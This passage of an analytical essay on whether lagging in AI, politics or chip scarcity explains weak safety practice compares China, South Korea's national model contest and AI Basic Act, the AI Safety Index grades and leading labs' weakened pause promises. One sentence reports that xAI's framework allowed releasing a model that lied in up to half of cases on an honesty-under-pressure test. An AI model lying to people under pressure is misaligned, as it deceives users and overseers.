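China's record on the ozone layer is more encouraging. The Montreal Protocol, an international agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the layer, gave developing countries later deadlines and money for new equipment. China agreed to stop making the gas CFC-11 by 2010. A few years later, monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected rising CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, where factories were using it illegally to make foam. Chinese authorities cracked down after scientists published the evidence, and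 emissions fell.

Beijing had accepted a limit that local businesses then broke, and foreign measurements helped to restore compliance. An illegal training run would release no gas for a foreign station to detect, so inspectors would need access to chip records and data centres, including those that provincial governments helped build and might want to protect.

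## Whether lagging is the cause, or politics and scarcity

China is behind in AI, but it is also a one-party state, it is short of advanced chips, and it began researching AI safety later than the United States. Any of these could explain why its laboratories have published few safety results, or why the tests it requires before launch focus on forbidden content. All four have been true for years, so nobody can tell from China's conduct alone which one matters.

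The four explanations do predict different things if circumstances change.

| Explanation | China catches up | China gets plenty of chips | A democracy falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Laboratories take more care | More care only if the gap narrows | Its laboratories cut corners too |
| One-party rule | Little change | Little change | Its laboratories stay careful and open |
| Chip shortage | Little change unless chips are also plentiful | Safety research grows | Its laboratories do well if they can buy chips |
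| Inexperience | Care grows with time, whatever the gap | Little change | Depends on how long its researchers have worked on safety |

The causes also affect one another. The chip shortage is one reason for the lag, and Washington restricts chip sales partly because it distrusts China's government. If the controls ended, Chinese laboratories would have more chips and would probably be less far behind. If they then became more careful, an observer could not tell which change was responsible. The prediction about catching up is also uncertain, because in some race models a narrower gap makes everyone more reckless. Countries and companies that share only some of China's circumstances offer a better test.

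### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea is a democracy that trails in AI and is free to buy the best American chips. In June 2025 its government began a contest that rewards success much as its cheap credit for exporters did in the 1960s, except that the main prize is computing power. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) gives the original goal as a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The science ministry chose five teams and planned to eliminate some at each stage.

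In January 2026 the government dropped two teams from the contest. Digital Today reported that NC AI scored too low, while Naver Cloud scored well enough but failed a test of independence. A team could borrow an open-source design, but it had to reset the weights and train the model from scratch. The government wanted a model that no foreign supplier could restrict or withdraw. The startup Motif Technologies then joined through an extra selection round.

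The ministry eliminated Motif in August, although Motif's model was the strongest of the four on the Artificial Analysis index. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert evaluation for 35 and user evaluation for 25. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) reports that Motif scored 47.4 on the index and LG AI Research 31.0, but LG finished with 69.0 points overall and Motif with 65.8. Motif was ranked last by the experts, by a panel of startup executives and by 185 members of the public. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) quotes the vice minister as saying that Motif had done less well on usability and applicability.

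So the Korean government gave usefulness more weight than benchmark rank, whereas the pessimistic account would expect it to simply reward the highest score. But safety had little to do with that. Reliability, safety and social safety were three of eight areas in a benchmark worth 15 points, so if the areas counted equally, the three were worth 5.6 points out of 100. Even a perfect score on the whole benchmark would have left Motif at 68.1, still behind LG. A zero in all three areas would have lowered LG's score by about 4.8 points, enough for it to lose its place. A team that failed almost completely on safety could therefore be eliminated, but the others had little reason to do more than pass.

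The independence rule was much stricter, since Naver Cloud broke it and points elsewhere could not make up for that. The reported criteria set no such minimum for safety, even though the country's AI Safety Institute helped with the first round's tests. The ministry did praise LG's model for reliability and risk management, and the experts ranked LG first, so careful work may have helped a little.

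South Korea's political system made a clearer difference to disclosure. After Motif was eliminated from the national AI model project, it publicly demanded its scores and the criteria (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry released every team's detailed results the same day, after the other teams agreed. China's state testers, by contrast, usually don't name the models they test.

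### A safety law that covers no Korean model

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and includes safety duties for the most powerful models. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that would require developers of these models to identify, assess and reduce risks, manage incidents and report to the government. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists the criteria for a covered model, which include using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government believed no model in the world met these criteria when the act took effect.

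The national contestants are nowhere near the threshold. The ministry offered each surviving team computing power for the second half of 2026 that would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent, 안 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. That is a plausible price for about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If each chip runs at 40% of its rated speed for ordinary 16-bit training, a team that used all of them for six months would perform

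1,000 chips × 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is about a seventh of the threshold. Faster, less precise arithmetic might double the total, but the model would still be exempt.

Penalties are light too. The ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone for at least the first year, except after serious harm such as a death, and the largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece about the draft rules, Min argues that the government put industrial promotion so far ahead of oversight that the law is largely symbolic, and points out that the threshold is ten times the European Union's. The science ministry promotes the industry, enforces the act and runs the contest, whose criteria it sets in consultation with the teams. A democracy can evidently give one ministry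 the same conflicting jobs that China gives its industry ministry.

Members of parliament introduced nine amendments to the law between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Some would strengthen the law. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, and another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Others would loosen the rules on labelling AI-generated content.

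### What Korea did when the frontier moved away

By autumn 2026 officials admitted that the original target had become harder to reach. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) links the change partly to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The government will still choose two finalists in February 2027, but a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) is due to start in March. The finalists will have to compete with everyone else for this money, according to *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026).

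The Korean state will invest by taking equity, and companies must match its money. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reported that 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest is for training data. Officials had also begun to doubt whether they should divide chips among several teams, and *Second round of the extended match* (Money Today, 2026) raised the possibility that they would back a single large model.

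Gerschenkron's theory predicts much of this. As the gap looked larger, the state committed more money and considered concentrating it. The link from lag to organisation therefore does not depend on one-party rule. The link from organisation to safety is less clear. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave cybersecurity threats as one reason for the new programme, and the AI Safety Institute now tests Korean and foreign models for hacking, national-security risks and autonomous behaviour, according to 정's *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (2026). The institute is still new to this work, and the government published its first official safety evaluation of a Korean model only in December 2025. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reported that the model, from Kakao, beat Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, both well over a year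 old.

South Korea's teams have also been short of computing power, so we cannot yet separate the effects of lag from those of scarcity in their record. The shortage comes from limited budgets rather than an embargo, and the new programme should ease it. Ten thousand chips, even if no faster than the B200, would pass the act's safety threshold in a little over four months.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

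No Korean company appears in the AI Safety Index, the most useful current comparison of developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes it twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. Independent experts grade each one in six areas, then convert the grades to numbers and average them. The areas are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, while xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

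The experts work from public information and what the companies send them. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs. Future of Life Institute's *2026 Summer AI Safety Index* (2026) states that it aims to pressure companies by making their practices visible, which makes disclosure valuable in itself.

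This probably favours companies that publish in English. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory run the same ten tests. The American one publishes all ten results in English, while the Chinese one publishes two and files the other eight with officials in Chinese. A reviewer who relies on English documents will see five times as much work from the American laboratory. The winter edition acknowledged that limited disclosure accounted for part of the gap between the top three companies and the rest. But xAI and Mistral publish in English, so language cannot explain why they failed.

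The index may also be unfair to developers of weaker models. A company has less need to test whether its model can help with advanced cyberattacks if the model can barely write an exploit. That could excuse some of Mistral's low score, but it does little to excuse xAI's.

### Trailing without a state plan

Mistral operates in a democracy, under the strictest general AI law of any major economy, and can buy any chip it can afford. It signed the international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 and the European Union's code of practice in 2025. It still came last in the index, a contrast the Future of Life Institute calls "European dissonance". The grade came out in July 2026, a month before the Union could enforce its rules for general-purpose models, so it reflects how Mistral behaved when it had duties but faced little risk of a fine. Mistral's chief executive had joined other business leaders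 in asking the Union to postpone parts of the law. A smaller company trying to catch up may find it harder to bear the cost of such rules than a leader does.

xAI is a better test of whether scarcity is to blame, because it has had more computing power than almost anyone. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, years after its main rivals. In July 2025 its Grok 4 model briefly reached the top of the Artificial Analysis ranking, but xAI released it without a safety report and published one only in August. The company's safety framework, also from August 2025, allowed it to release a model that lied in up to half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. In January 2026 CNN reported that three members of its already small safety team had recently left, as Grok users were producing sexualised images of real people. Catching up had not made xAI noticeably more careful.

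Meta also had plenty of chips and trailed, but it took a different course. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk of a major cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack, and to withhold any model that posed a high risk. Two months later it published the weights of its Llama 4 models. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the risk reviews for changes to its apps, which staff had previously done. Yet Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the July 2026 index, partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

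Formal promises would have predicted these results poorly. xAI signed the safety chapter of the European code, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Both were lagging American companies with plenty of chips and no state direction, so of the explanations in the first table, only inexperience might account for the difference between them. The priorities of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg probably mattered more.

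### Leaders have loosened their promises

The leading companies have also become less strict under competition. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, Axios reported.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that the danger had changed, and would announce any relaxation.

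Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Time magazine reported that the new policy committed the company to delay development only if its leaders thought that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued. In effect, the company said it would be less cautious if it fell behind, which is unusually direct evidence that position can affect safety policy. The policy also suggests that a close rival can weaken a leader's precautions, as the race models predict.

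Both companies later delayed some training, in late 2026, so a weaker promise did not rule out restraint.

### What nine companies can show

| Developers | Position | Political system and state role | Advanced chips | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Leading | Democracy, private direction | Plentiful | First to third in the index, but weaker pause promises |
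| Meta | Behind | Democracy, private direction | Plentiful | Fourth, also with a weaker pause promise |
| xAI | Behind, except briefly in 2025 | Democracy, private direction | Plentiful | Seventh, failing grade |
| Mistral | Behind | Democracy, European Union law | Limited by money | Ninth, failing grade |
| LG, SK Telecom, Upstage | Behind | Democracy, state-run contest | Limited by money | Not graded; safety a small part of selection |
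| Z.ai, Alibaba | Behind | One-party state | Restricted | Fifth and sixth |
| DeepSeek | Behind | One-party state | Restricted | Eighth, failing grade |

Whether a company leads or trails fits the grades better than its country's political system does. The three leaders took the top three of the nine places, which would happen by chance once in 84 times. Among the six trailing companies, the Chinese ones came fifth, sixth and eighth, an average of 6.3, and the others came fourth, seventh and ninth, an average of 6.7. There is therefore no sign that Chinese developers do worse than others that are behind. Chips explain little of the ranking either, since xAI came below two Chinese companies that have far fewer of them.

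But age could explain the bottom of the index just as well. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek, the three companies that failed, were all founded in 2023 and are the youngest of the nine. That pattern also has a one in 84 chance of arising at random. With so few companies, anyone who looks for enough patterns will find several that seem unlikely to be accidental. Age doesn't explain the whole ranking, because Anthropic is the fourth youngest and came first. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and it might have been careful wherever it stood in the race.

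The companies are not independent cases either. Researchers move between them, they copy one another's policies, and they score higher on the index for practices that the leaders largely invented. A company's position may also result partly from whatever made it careful. A company with a reputation for safety might attract better researchers and cautious business customers, and then pull ahead.

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that no one-party state leads in AI. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead and remained secretive, politics would become a more convincing explanation. DeepSeek's recent outside assessment and release policy are some evidence against both lag and scarcity as explanations, and growing experience explains them better.

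South Korea may provide a better test of whether lagging or scarcity is the cause from 2027, when its developers should have far more chips but will probably still be behind. If the government then makes safety a condition of funding, as it did with independence, it will be harder to argue that a trailing state has to neglect safety. If safety still counts for only a few points in funding decisions, a shortage of chips will be a less convincing explanation.
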